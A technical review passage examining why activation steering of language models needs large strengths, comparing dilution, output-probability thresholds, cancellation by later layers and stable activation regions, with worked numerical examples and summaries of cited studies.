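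A defender of the explanation could reply that several layers may write a natural concept again, at several token positions and together with related features, while the user adds one vector at one layer. This is plausible, but it attributes the difference to how the later layers react, the term R(α), rather than to the growth of the stream. If those layers treated the added vector like the natural concept, they would reinforce it in the same way.

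Dilution also predicts the wrong shape for the response curve. If the stream grows by a factor g after the injection and nothing else happens, the effect at the output depends only on α / g. The curve therefore stretches along the α axis but keeps its shape. With g = 2.9, an effect that would have appeared at α = 1 appears at α = 2.9, and a behaviour that would have increased steadily from α = 0 still does, but more slowly. The ratio between the strength that works and the strength that produces gibberish also stays the same. Disruption of the early layers could lower the upper limit of the usable range, but a flat start to the curve has to come from a nonlinear response, either in the later layers or in the step from logits to text.

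## The view that output probabilities must cross a threshold

The step from logits to text can by itself make weak steering appear to do nothing. Suppose each unit of steering strength raises the target token's logit by the same amount. The softmax turns this steady rise into an S-curve. The token's probability barely changes at first, climbs steeply as the token catches up with its competitors, and then levels off near 100%. Users see only the tokens that the system picks, so on this view weak steering changes the probabilities from the start but has little visible effect until the target becomes a likely choice.

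### A two-token example

Take a model with only two possible next tokens. The target's logit starts 6 below the other token's, and each unit of α adds 1 to it. The target's probability is then

p(target) = 1 / (1 + exp(6 − α))

| Steering strength α | Target's logit relative to the other | Probability of the target | Chance of at least one target in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 behind | 0.25% | 2% |
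| 3 | 3 behind | 4.7% | 38% |
| 6 | level | 50% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 3 ahead | 95% | almost 100% |

Each unit of steering strength α multiplies the target's odds by about 2.7, but its probability rises by about 0.25 percentage points per unit at α = 0 and 25 points per unit at α = 6. Raising α from 0 to 3 makes the target 19 times as likely, but someone who reads a single answer will probably miss the change.

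Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the output stays the same until α passes 6 and then flips. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) generalizes this to any number of tokens, proving that the greedy choice cannot change while its logit lead over the runner-up exceeds the range of the logit changes (the largest change minus the smallest).

The same paper derives an upper limit on how much probability can move between tokens when the logit changes span a given range. For a range of 3 at ordinary sampling settings, the limit is tanh(3/4), or about 64 percentage points. A target that starts 1.5 logits behind reaches this limit, rising from 18% to 82%. The target in the table starts much further behind, so the same 3 logits raise its probability by only 4.5 points.

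Published steering strengths may differ so much partly because the target answers have different probabilities before steering. Panickssery and colleagues raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 with α = 1, but that answer started near 50%, where the S-curve is steepest. The change is a shift of roughly 1.3 logits, an imprecise figure because the probabilities are averages over many questions. The same shift would raise an answer that starts at 0.25% to only 0.9%. Multiple-choice tests can therefore detect weak steering that has no visible effect on open-ended text.

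Sampling makes the threshold less sharp than greedy decoding does. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when the top word has a probability of 0.45, sampling picks some other word more often than not. At that probability, the chance of picking the top word ten times in a row is about 1 in 2,900. An unlikely token therefore has many chances to appear in a long passage. A target with a 4.7% chance at each of 50 positions would appear at least once 91% of the time. Under sampling, weak steering is most likely to go unnoticed when one token decides the behaviour, such as the first word of a refusal, or when the target starts much further behind than 6 logits.

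Generation can also make the change more abrupt. Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next, so one early word about the steered topic makes further ones more likely. This may be why most first attempts in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a study of models that return to their task while under steering, either stayed on topic or derailed completely. Weak steering had hardly any effect on the answers.

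### A simplified model without later layers

In a 2026 ICML paper, Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the mathematics of steering strength in a simplified model. The model has one vector h for each context and no attention, normalization or later layers, so the steered vector goes straight to the logits.

The paper assumes that each concept has its own set of tokens, that these sets don't overlap, and that a context contains tokens from only one concept. It also assumes that every token is more likely after contexts of its own concept than after any other context, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions about concepts are unrealistic, because real texts mix concepts, and abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of words.

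Under these assumptions, steering with a difference-of-means vector multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

steered p(token) ∝ p(token) × exp(α × M(token))

M measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a token is in the texts with the concept than in the texts without it. It is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

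For example, suppose we steer towards joy and there are three tokens: "table" with M = 0, "happy" with M = 1 and "joyful" with M = 2.

| Steering strength α | "table" | "happy" | "joyful" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 82% | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| 2 | 51% | 20% | 29% | 49% |
| 3 | 16% | 17% | 67% | 84% |
| 4 | 3% | 8% | 89% | 97% |

The probability of "happy" rises at first, peaks at about 20% and then falls as "joyful" gains. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises and then falls in this way as α increases, except for the tokens with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Increasing α keeps raising that average, so it passes the M of one token after another.

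Tokens outside the target concept reach their peak probability at lower steering strengths than tokens inside it. This leaves a range of strengths where the output favours the concept but several words are still likely. Above that range, probability concentrates on a few tokens, which could explain some of the repetition at high strengths. The peaks also shift with the context, so the best strength depends on the prompt.

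The probability of the whole concept follows an S-curve, as in the last column. This follows from a theorem that the log odds of the target concept (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else) always rise with α. Their slope is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. Since both averages change with α, the S can be stretched or lopsided. According to the paper's text, some other concepts return to their unsteered probability under strong steering, but under its formula their probabilities go to zero.

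A further theorem concerns damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure it by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For α near zero,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

where the variance is an average over contexts. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the damage but only about doubles the shift in log odds, so gentle steering is cheap. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error. Real models are not exactly at that minimum, so the proof does not rule out a vector that slightly improves one of them.

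### Why very strong steering overrides the prompt

For full transformers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proof that the later layers' reaction R(α) stays bounded rests on normalization. Before applying its learned weights, a common version of normalization turns each sublayer's input into

√d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of coordinates. The result has length √d whether the stream's length is 100 or 100,000. A sublayer with fixed weights can produce only outputs of limited length from such inputs. The model has a fixed number of sublayers, so their total reaction is limited too.

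Suppose the later layers' reaction has a maximum length of 500. It could cancel all of a push of length 50 but at most 10% of a push of length 5,000.

Once the added vector dominates the final stream, the model predicts the same distribution of tokens after every prompt. Cross-entropy then stops following the α² rule and levels off.

This result applies only to very strong steering. Even a limited reaction from later layers can be large compared with weak steering, so the proof does not show whether those layers cancel it.

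### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. They used 12 concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and sycophancy. In the main experiments, they built each vector from 500 texts with the concept and 500 without it, and added it to every prompt position at a middle layer.

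To check whether the probabilities of individual tokens rise and fall, they took the eight most probable tokens at α = 200 and traced their probabilities at lower strengths. Most rose and then fell as strength increased, while a few rose throughout. The top tokens for joy included "happiness" and "laughter", and those for mathematics included "algebra" and "Pythagorean". When they steered early layers, the top tokens were less often related to the concept.

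The predictions about damage matched the results well. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 in all the models and levelled off at high strengths.

The S-curve for concepts had more exceptions. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asked a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. In their appendix, they describe the prediction as "partially verified (more often true than false)". The curves were erratic for early layers, less consistent in Llama 2, and less clean for lying than for joy. In some cases, punctuation marks became the most probable tokens over a range of strengths, and the concept faded from the text.

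Scoring errors by the judge caused some departures. For Gemma 3 1B and the concept of evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. The first rise shrank considerably when the researchers gave the judge examples of related words that should not count.

The judge was also usually instructed to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. A curve can therefore stay high after the text has become useless. This may be why these curves often level off, whereas most trait scores in Bas and Novak's experiments declined under strong steering.

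The results for lying also suggest that a model that defines a concept as a set of words may not apply to behaviours that depend on the meaning of a whole sentence. The top tokens for lying included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which are associated with lying, but using them does not make a statement false.

### Steering as a shift in prior belief

Bigelow and colleagues derive an S-curve from Bayesian statistics. They treat the model as if it had a degree of belief in a concept, such as the idea that it should answer as a psychopathic persona. Examples in the prompt provide evidence for the concept, and steering changes the prior belief, meaning the belief before any evidence. The formula is

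log odds of the concept = b + aα + γN^(1−δ)

Here b is the starting log odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants γ and δ describe how the evidence accumulates, with each further example adding less. The paper instead writes m for steering strength and α for the exponent δ.

The term aα follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If the log odds of a concept are a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adding αv changes the log odds by α times a constant in every context. The resulting change in probability still depends on the starting probability.

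Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each dataset contains 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement, and "Yes" matches the persona for half of them. They varied α from −10 to 10 and put up to 128 earlier exchanges that matched the persona into the prompt. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the logits, so the measurements don't depend on which token the model samples.

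For each persona, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of steering strength and number of examples. When they left out some strengths and predicted the results for them, the correlation with the measured probabilities averaged 0.98. It was between 0.97 and 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to show. These correlations are high partly because many of the probabilities lie on long plateaus near 100%, which are easy to predict. Predicting how many examples make the persona more likely than not is a harder test, and the correlation for it was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for Qwen.

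Steering that has no visible effect by itself can also be detected from the number of examples needed to make the persona the more likely choice. With b = −6, a = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, which are invented values that match the two-token example, that number is 36 without steering, since √36 = 6. Steering with α = 3 lowers it to 9, even though the persona's probability without any examples is still only 4.7%. If later layers had cancelled the push, the number would still be 36. In the experiments, positive steering did reduce the number of examples needed, which is good evidence that the push reached the logits.

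The formula works only over a limited range of strengths, from about −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Outside these ranges, the probability of matching the persona moved towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. This fits the proof that very strong steering makes the output independent of the prompt, because a model that gives the same answer to every question matches the persona on exactly half of them.

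Steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in Microsoft's phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages over 100 prompts better than individual responses, so it may miss prompts on which the vector works poorly.

### How much the threshold explains

A separate experiment supports the idea that steering can have a steady underlying effect even when behaviour changes unevenly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, paired an answer that expresses a concept with one that expresses its opposite and compared the probabilities that a steered model gave to the two. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the log odds typically rose about linearly at small strengths, with no flat stretch at the start, and then flattened. The combined probability of the two answers was highest near α = 0 and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Xu and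 colleagues followed Bigelow and colleagues in their choice of layers and also tested psychopathy, so the two studies overlap considerably.

The simplified model has no layers after the steering point, so an S-curve in behaviour can arise without any correction by later layers. Text that barely changes at low steering strengths is therefore weak evidence that the model resists the vector. To show resistance, the logits or the probabilities of rare tokens would also have to barely change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly point out that sampling can make a concept's frequency look constant while its tokens are becoming more probable.

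The threshold can also explain why the change is so abrupt. Raising a token from 5% to 95% always takes about 6 logits. If the token starts 6 logits behind and gains 1 per unit of α, the strength has to triple, from about 3 to 9. If it starts 19 behind, the strength only has to rise from about 16 to 22, which is less than 40%. The step from 8 to 11 that made the Eiffel Tower appear in the answer to the business prompt was proportionally similar, but finding out whether the tower really started that far behind would require measuring the logits.

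The threshold explains the shape of the response curve better than the amount of amplification, because it does not explain why each unit of steering strength moves the logits so little. A target that is 6 logits behind needs α = 6 if each unit adds 1 logit, but α = 60 if each unit adds 0.1. Bigelow and colleagues estimate this rate from the model's behaviour and do not derive it from the network. Dilution, cancellation by later layers or a poorly chosen direction could all reduce it.

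The threshold explanation also applies only to the end of the computation. If a small push barely changes the residual stream several layers later, the softmax over output tokens cannot be the cause, because the model has not yet computed any logits. Researchers have measured such flat responses inside the network, and explaining them requires looking at what the later layers do with the added vector.

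## The view that later layers cancel the added vector

The layers after the injection point may cancel an added vector by writing its negative to the residual stream. If they can do this only up to some limit, they remove small vectors completely and large ones only in part.

Such cancellation could produce a flat response inside the network, before the softmax. It could also explain why an added vector has less effect than a natural feature of similar size. For example, the later layers might keep the Eiffel Tower feature in a text about Paris, where the context supports it, but erase it when steering adds it to a request for business ideas.

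### Adjacent layers partly oppose each other

The main evidence comes from Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They recorded every layer contribution on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. For each pair of layers, they then calculated the cosine similarity between the two contributions a and b at the same token:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

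The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For adjacent layers, the cosines averaged about −0.2, with typical values between −0.3 and −0.15 and lows near −0.4. They would mostly be zero or positive if layers only added to what earlier layers wrote, so each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer just before it wrote. The paper calls this the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism. Layers further apart mostly wrote vectors at right angles or in similar directions.

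A cosine of −0.2 is unlikely to arise by chance in a space with many dimensions. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates, so the cosines of independent random vectors have a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real layer contributions vary mainly along 500 to 800 directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also measured the cosines between contributions from different tokens, which had a standard deviation of about 0.033. They count a contribution as a correction if its cosine is −0.1 or lower, about three standard deviations below zero on this stricter baseline.

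The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Models learn it during pretraining. OLMo 7B showed no consistent pattern after 5% of its training, but opposing contributions had begun to appear by 21% and became stronger after that.

One possible cause is normalization. It removes the stream's length from a sublayer's input, so the sublayer may write too much and the next layer may then remove the excess. But the correction also appears in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalize differently, so normalization is probably not the whole cause.

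Tokens whose meaning depends on context received more corrections. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline received about 12.4 corrections across the layers, and "sustainability" about 7.6. Every 1,000 tokens of added context brought roughly one more correction per token.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may be the reason. Yet steering is difficult in these families too. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL with a vector nearly ten times as long as the residual stream, and Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect in phi-4-mini. Adjacent-layer correction is therefore unlikely to be the only reason steering needs large amplification.

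### What the next layer removes

Opposing contributions could have a common cause, so Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer responds directly to another. They added αa to the next layer's input, where a is the earlier layer's contribution, and varied α from −1 to 1. The next layer therefore received anything from none of the contribution (α = −1) to double its normal strength (α = 1).

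As α increased, the cosine between a and the next layer's contribution became more negative, roughly linearly. When a was missing, the cosine became positive, especially in early layers, so the next layer wrote part of a itself. This is good evidence that the next layer adjusts to the one before it.

The cosine can become more negative even as the next layer removes a smaller share of the added vector a. Suppose that the next layer's contribution always has the same length as the original a, and that doubling a changes the cosine from −0.2 to −0.3. If the original length is 1, the layer removes 0.2 out of 1 (20%) before the doubling and 0.3 out of 2 (15%) after it.

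To find out which directions the next layer removes, Patrawala and colleagues calculated its Jacobian J. This matrix approximates how the layer's contribution b changes when a small vector Δ enters its input:

new contribution ≈ b + JΔ

If Δ is an eigenvector of J, then JΔ = λΔ for some number λ, and the residual stream contains (1 + λ)Δ after the layer. The layer erases Δ if λ is −1, leaves it unchanged if λ is 0, and strengthens it by half if λ is 0.5.

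For each pair of layers, the analysis used the 50 eigenvectors along which a was largest. The values of λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5 in 50 pairs that showed the correction, and near 0 in 50 pairs that didn't. The next layer seems to fully reverse some of the earlier layer's content and reinforce some of the rest, rather than weakening everything equally.

The fifty directions account for only about 15% of the variance of a, so most of the contribution may behave differently. The Jacobian is also an approximation that holds for small changes, with an error of about 5% when Δ is less than a tenth the size of a.

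Patrawala and colleagues used a symmetrized Jacobian, the average of J and its transpose. This preserves the part of the layer's response that lies along Δ but loses information about the part at right angles to it. A value of −1 therefore means that none of the push remains in its original direction, but the layer may have rotated it to another direction instead of erasing it.

### Propose-and-reject

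Patrawala and colleagues interpret these results with the propose-and-reject hypothesis. One layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer's attention sublayer gathers context and removes the wrong ones. In their example, a layer processing the token "202" in "1,808,202" might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might keep only "million". They say they did not test the hypothesis.

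An added steering vector resembles a wrong candidate when nothing in the prompt supports it. This would explain why steering above the Eiffel Tower feature's natural maximum had no obvious effect on the business prompt. It could also explain why the same amount of steering worked on "Who are you?", which contains little context that might conflict with the Eiffel Tower.

The paper argues, briefly and cautiously, that if corrections oppose an amplified feature, the user may have to exceed the model's capacity for correction. This may be why Templeton and colleagues used up to ten times a feature's maximum. In the abstract of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead use this claim to explain why interventions on features fail at low magnitude.

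Patrawala and colleagues amplified a layer's own contribution and measured the next layer's response. They did not add a steering vector, such as an SAE feature or a difference-of-means vector, or check whether the model's text changed. For future work, they suggest steering along uncorrected directions identified using the Jacobian. This would be a good test, because if the explanation is right, vectors in those directions should work at lower relative strengths than equally relevant vectors in corrected directions.

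### How much amplification correction could explain

The average correction is too weak to explain a need for tenfold amplification. The share of a that the next layer removes is

share removed = −cosine(a, b) × ‖b‖ / ‖a‖

If the two contributions are equally long and their cosine is −0.2, the second cancels 20% of the first. The user can compensate by steering with 1.25 times the strength (1 / 0.8). Even a cosine of −0.4 requires only about 1.7 times the strength. To cancel 90% at a cosine of −0.2, the second contribution would have to be 4.5 times as long as the first.

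Correction could have a much larger effect on a vector that lies mostly in directions the next layer reverses. Suppose the layer fully reverses some directions and leaves the others alone. The table shows the required strength for different fractions of the steering vector's squared length in the reversed directions.

| Share of squared length in reversed directions | Push left along the original direction | Strength needed to compensate |
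|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 × |
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 × |
| 50% | 50% | 2 × |
| 90% | 10% | 10 × |
| 99% | 1% | 100 × |

Tenfold amplification therefore requires 90% of the steering vector's squared length to lie in reversed directions. Patrawala and colleagues did not measure this share for any vector. The 2025 abstract calls the corrected subspace small, while the 2026 version calls the reinforced subspace the smaller of the two. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, but many may be too close to zero to matter.

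Several layers could also each remove a small part of the added vector. If ten layers each erased 20% of what was left, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, would survive, and the user would need roughly nine times the strength to compensate. But when the model corrects its own contributions, almost all of the correction comes from the next layer. A steering vector might trigger the correction repeatedly if every layer processed it as a new wrong candidate, but testing this would take a separate experiment.

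### A correction with a limit

Normalization limits how much the later layers can react in total, so a strong enough added vector can overpower any correction. For an assumed limit of 30 units, the next table compares layers that cancel as much of the added vector as the limit allows with layers that cancel only a fifth of it.

| Length of push | Left over if layers erase all of it, up to 30 | Left over if layers erase a fifth of it, up to 30 |
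|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 30 | 0 | 24 |
| 40 | 10 | 32 |
| 60 | 30 | 48 |
| 300 | 270 | 270 |

Full correction reproduces both puzzling features of steering. An added vector has no effect up to a length of 30, and lengthening it from 40 to 60 triples what remains after correction, which could explain the narrow usable range. Correcting only a fifth produces neither feature, and is closer to the average that Patrawala and colleagues measured.

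They did find signs of a limit, as the correction began to weaken in most cases once α exceeded 2. Their main text describes this threshold as twice the earlier layer's normal strength, but in their formula α = 2 triples the layer's contribution.

These multiples are not comparable with the tenfold setting for Claude, because Patrawala and colleagues amplified a layer's whole contribution, while Templeton and colleagues amplified one feature relative to its maximum.

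For the Eiffel Tower experiment, which used a version of the same Llama model, α can be roughly converted to a vector length. The length of the stream there was about equal to the layer number. If the next layer's contribution is at right angles to the stream, its length must be √(16² − 15²), or about 5.6, to lengthen the stream from 15 to 16. An α of 2 then adds a vector of length about 11, which matches the coefficient at which the tower appeared in the answer to the business prompt. The match may be a coincidence, since the limit may differ between a layer's own contribution and an SAE feature, and the estimate would halve if the main text's figure is correct.

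### Self-repair after removing a component

Researchers had found that models can compensate for missing parts before anyone described adjacent-layer correction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on unrelated prompts. When the model was completing factual statements, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the right answer, making up for part of the loss. Later feed-forward sublayers, which normally lowered the answer's logit, also lowered it less.

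Copy suppression is one mechanism behind such self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logit of a word when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. If a researcher removes the component that predicted the word, the head has less to suppress. This reduced suppression explained 39% of the self-repair in one setting.

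In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change expected from losing the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's direct effect.

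Some of these mechanisms would not work against an added vector. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the repair to the final normalization. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so normalization scales up what remains, including the support for the correct token. Adding a steering vector usually lengthens the stream, so normalization scales down what was already there, which makes it easier for the vector to change the output. A backup component that takes over a missing function would also have nothing to replace.

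Erasure is the mechanism most likely to apply to steering as well. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons, which vary between prompts, erase part of what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.7 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. If the same neurons respond this way to a steering vector in the head's direction, they would erase 70% of it, and the user would need about 3.3 times the strength to make up for the loss.

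Patrawala and colleagues found no adjacent-layer correction in GPT-2, but self-repair does occur in that model, so the two phenomena are at least partly separate. Later layers could therefore still counteract a steering vector in a model without adjacent-layer correction. Both phenomena differ from the recovery described in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, where a model returns to its task partway through a written answer.

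### How far an added vector survives

A more direct test is to add a vector and measure how much of it remains at each later layer. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how models learn from context, did this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from the activations. It used the weights of a probe for happiness as the steering vector. Adding the vector at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. The probes detected the effect at that layer but no longer detected it a few layers later. Steering a range of layers produced an effect that lasted to the output.

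The paper suggests that self-repair is the reason. But a probe measures only one direction at each layer, so the push may have shifted to other directions without disappearing. Steering more layers also adds a larger total push, which would help with or without self-repair.

Some evidence for a limited correction comes from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing one token after another. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes steering these models' internal estimate of how far the refinement has progressed. After a push at layer 6, probe readings of this estimate returned almost to normal by the final layers, but pushes towards extreme values left a lasting difference. We would expect this if strong steering overpowers a correction, although ordinary language models may not behave the same way.

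In other experiments, later layers changed an edit's direction without making it smaller. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) compares edits at different layers of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. An edit made directly at layer 10 had a relative strength of 2.5%. Edits made one and two layers earlier had relative strengths of about 3.0% and 3.5% when they reached layer 10, but pointed in different directions. In Qwen2.5, the layers in between weakened the intended pattern and changed the direction of what remained. Unlike vectors for a behaviour, these edits targeted the geometry of the activations, but they show that even a very small edit can persist through later layers.

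In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) measured how steering vectors for mathematical reasoning affect later layers in two models. They trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning, then compared the residual stream with and without steering at every later layer. At the next layer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change caused by steering had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its average over all tokens. The similarity then declined but stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the output.

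The change soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors that Sinii and colleagues had trained for later layers. But at the last layer, the average effects of vectors from almost all starting points had similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75. The later layers therefore transformed the change in a fairly consistent way. The cosines don't measure how much of the change's length remained. Training may also have favoured vectors that later layers do not cancel.

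Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a model still needs the original vector many layers after it is added. They built vectors from the outputs of attention heads on prompts that demonstrated a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They added each vector at an early layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it happened late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen2.5 7B and 18 to 25 in Llama 3.1 8B. The layers in between had apparently neither erased the vector nor replaced it with something that worked without it.

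The vectors in Shih and colleagues' main comparison were extremely strong, so they may have exceeded any limit on how much later layers can correct. For Qwen, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference in activations between a prompt that demonstrated the task correctly and one with shuffled answers. For Llama, it was 26 times as long. Adding the vector had 54% as much effect in Qwen, and 82% as much in Llama, as copying the activations from the correct prompt into every remaining layer.

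At the natural length, the same vectors produced only 0.7% and 1.7% of that reference effect. A simple proportional response predicts similar values. Dividing 54% by 77 gives 0.7%, and dividing 82% by 26 gives 3.2%, which is within the margin of error for Llama. The margins of error for both results include zero, so the experiment cannot distinguish a weak proportional response from complete cancellation. Shih and colleagues measured differences in log probability, so the softmax threshold could not have hidden a larger effect.

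Copying the correct prompt's own activation into just one layer also had almost no effect. That activation had a natural direction and length, so a poorly chosen vector cannot explain the result. Shih and colleagues changed the activation only at the last token of the prompt, and the earlier tokens still contained the shuffled answers. Attention in later layers could bring that information back. The model may therefore undo a small change by recomputing its original answer from the rest of the prompt, even if no layer writes the negative of the added vector.

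## The view that small pushes stay inside stable regions

Later layers could also make a small push ineffective without cancelling it. On this view, activations from real text lie inside stable regions, and the rest of the network computes nearly the same output from every point in a region. A weak steering vector has little effect because the activation stays in its current region. The output changes abruptly once the vector is strong enough to push the activation across a border.

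Researchers call the flat part of such a response an activation plateau. If steering produces plateaus, that would explain why it has a weak effect at low strengths and then changes the output suddenly at slightly higher ones. But most of the evidence comes from pushes in different directions, and at earlier layers, than people normally use for steering.

### Moving from one activation to another

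The basic experiment mixes the activations of two prompts. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of prompts A and B. They then ran the model on prompt A but replaced that activation with

h = A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1. For each value, they measured how far the stream after the last layer had moved from its position at t = 0. If the network responded in proportion, the halfway mixture would produce half the total change.

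For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the last layer of a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, while similar ones probably share a region. They scaled every curve to end at 1, so a straight line can represent a small overall change.

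They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The curves were close to straight in untrained models and became sharper with training and model size, so the architecture alone does not produce the plateaus. The softmax can't be responsible either, because it comes after the measurement.

Janiak and colleagues also mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma. A later study did find plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, so the exception may depend on the model version or the measurement method.

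### How far an activation can turn

The width of the plateau determines how strong a steering vector has to be. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations in an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards random directions while keeping their length constant. For activations from real text, the next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, but for artificial activations with the same mean and covariance, the probabilities changed from the start.

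If a steering vector is at right angles to the stream, turning the stream by 40° takes a relative strength of tan 40°, or about 0.84. The best relative strength in the Eiffel Tower experiment was about 0.5, which turns the stream by only 27°. A random push of that size would be well inside the plateau in GPT-2 Small. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, layers and kinds of direction.

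Heimersheim and Mendel measured the change in probabilities by KL divergence, which can make a response look flatter than it is. In any smooth network, KL divergence grows with the square of the push when the push is small, so every curve starts out somewhat flat. But the artificial activations had no comparable plateau under the same measure, and the difference also appeared in the late-layer activations.

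The same post also reported that plateaus seemed shorter when the push pointed towards another real activation than when it pointed towards an artificial one, which suggested that the network might be especially sensitive to real features. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note that he had become less confident in this result.

The reason was a problem with the directions. Moving from the original activation towards a target means adding a multiple of

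target − original

which partly erases the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, instead used the difference between two unrelated activations. These directions changed the output less, and it hardly mattered whether the two activations were real or artificial. The earlier result therefore probably came in large part from subtracting the original activation. The plateau itself survived, as most of the new curves still started with one.

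Lee and Heimersheim also pushed along SAE features that were inactive in the text. These pushes had more effect than pushes of the same length in uniformly random directions. Some types of SAE feature had more effect than pushes along the difference between two artificial activations, while others had less. Features from SAEs that use fewer features per token had the most effect.

Steering also moves the stream away from anything that real text would produce, and the plateau may be weaker there. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features. They found less pronounced plateaus around these than around real activations, even when the features had realistic strengths and angles to one another. A strongly steered stream may therefore be more sensitive to further changes, which could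 contribute to the narrow range of usable steering strengths.

### Where plateaus come from

Finlayson and colleagues attribute the flattening mainly to the feed-forward sublayers, based on their own observations and on experiments that Shinkle and Heimersheim published in October 2025. Shinkle and Heimersheim interpolated between prompts in GPT-2 Large and found that the plateaus disappeared when they held the output of the feed-forward sublayers constant, but hardly changed when they held the output of every attention sublayer constant. A version of the model without its usual normalization had almost identical plateaus.

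The plateaus also developed gradually, as each layer flattened the response a little more and made the border steeper. Vectors added in the middle of the network pass through fewer layers, so the plateaus should be weaker for them than the early-layer experiments suggest.

A plateau can appear even if the later layers don't erase the push. If a push has length 20 and no later layer responds to it, it still changes the sum at the last layer by 20. If crossing into another region changes that sum by 400, the change of 20 will look flat on the same graph. Giglemiani and colleagues describe the plateau in GPT-2 Small as a linear stretch before a sharp rise, as we would expect if the later layers neither amplified the push nor removed all of it.

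### Why a network may need error correction

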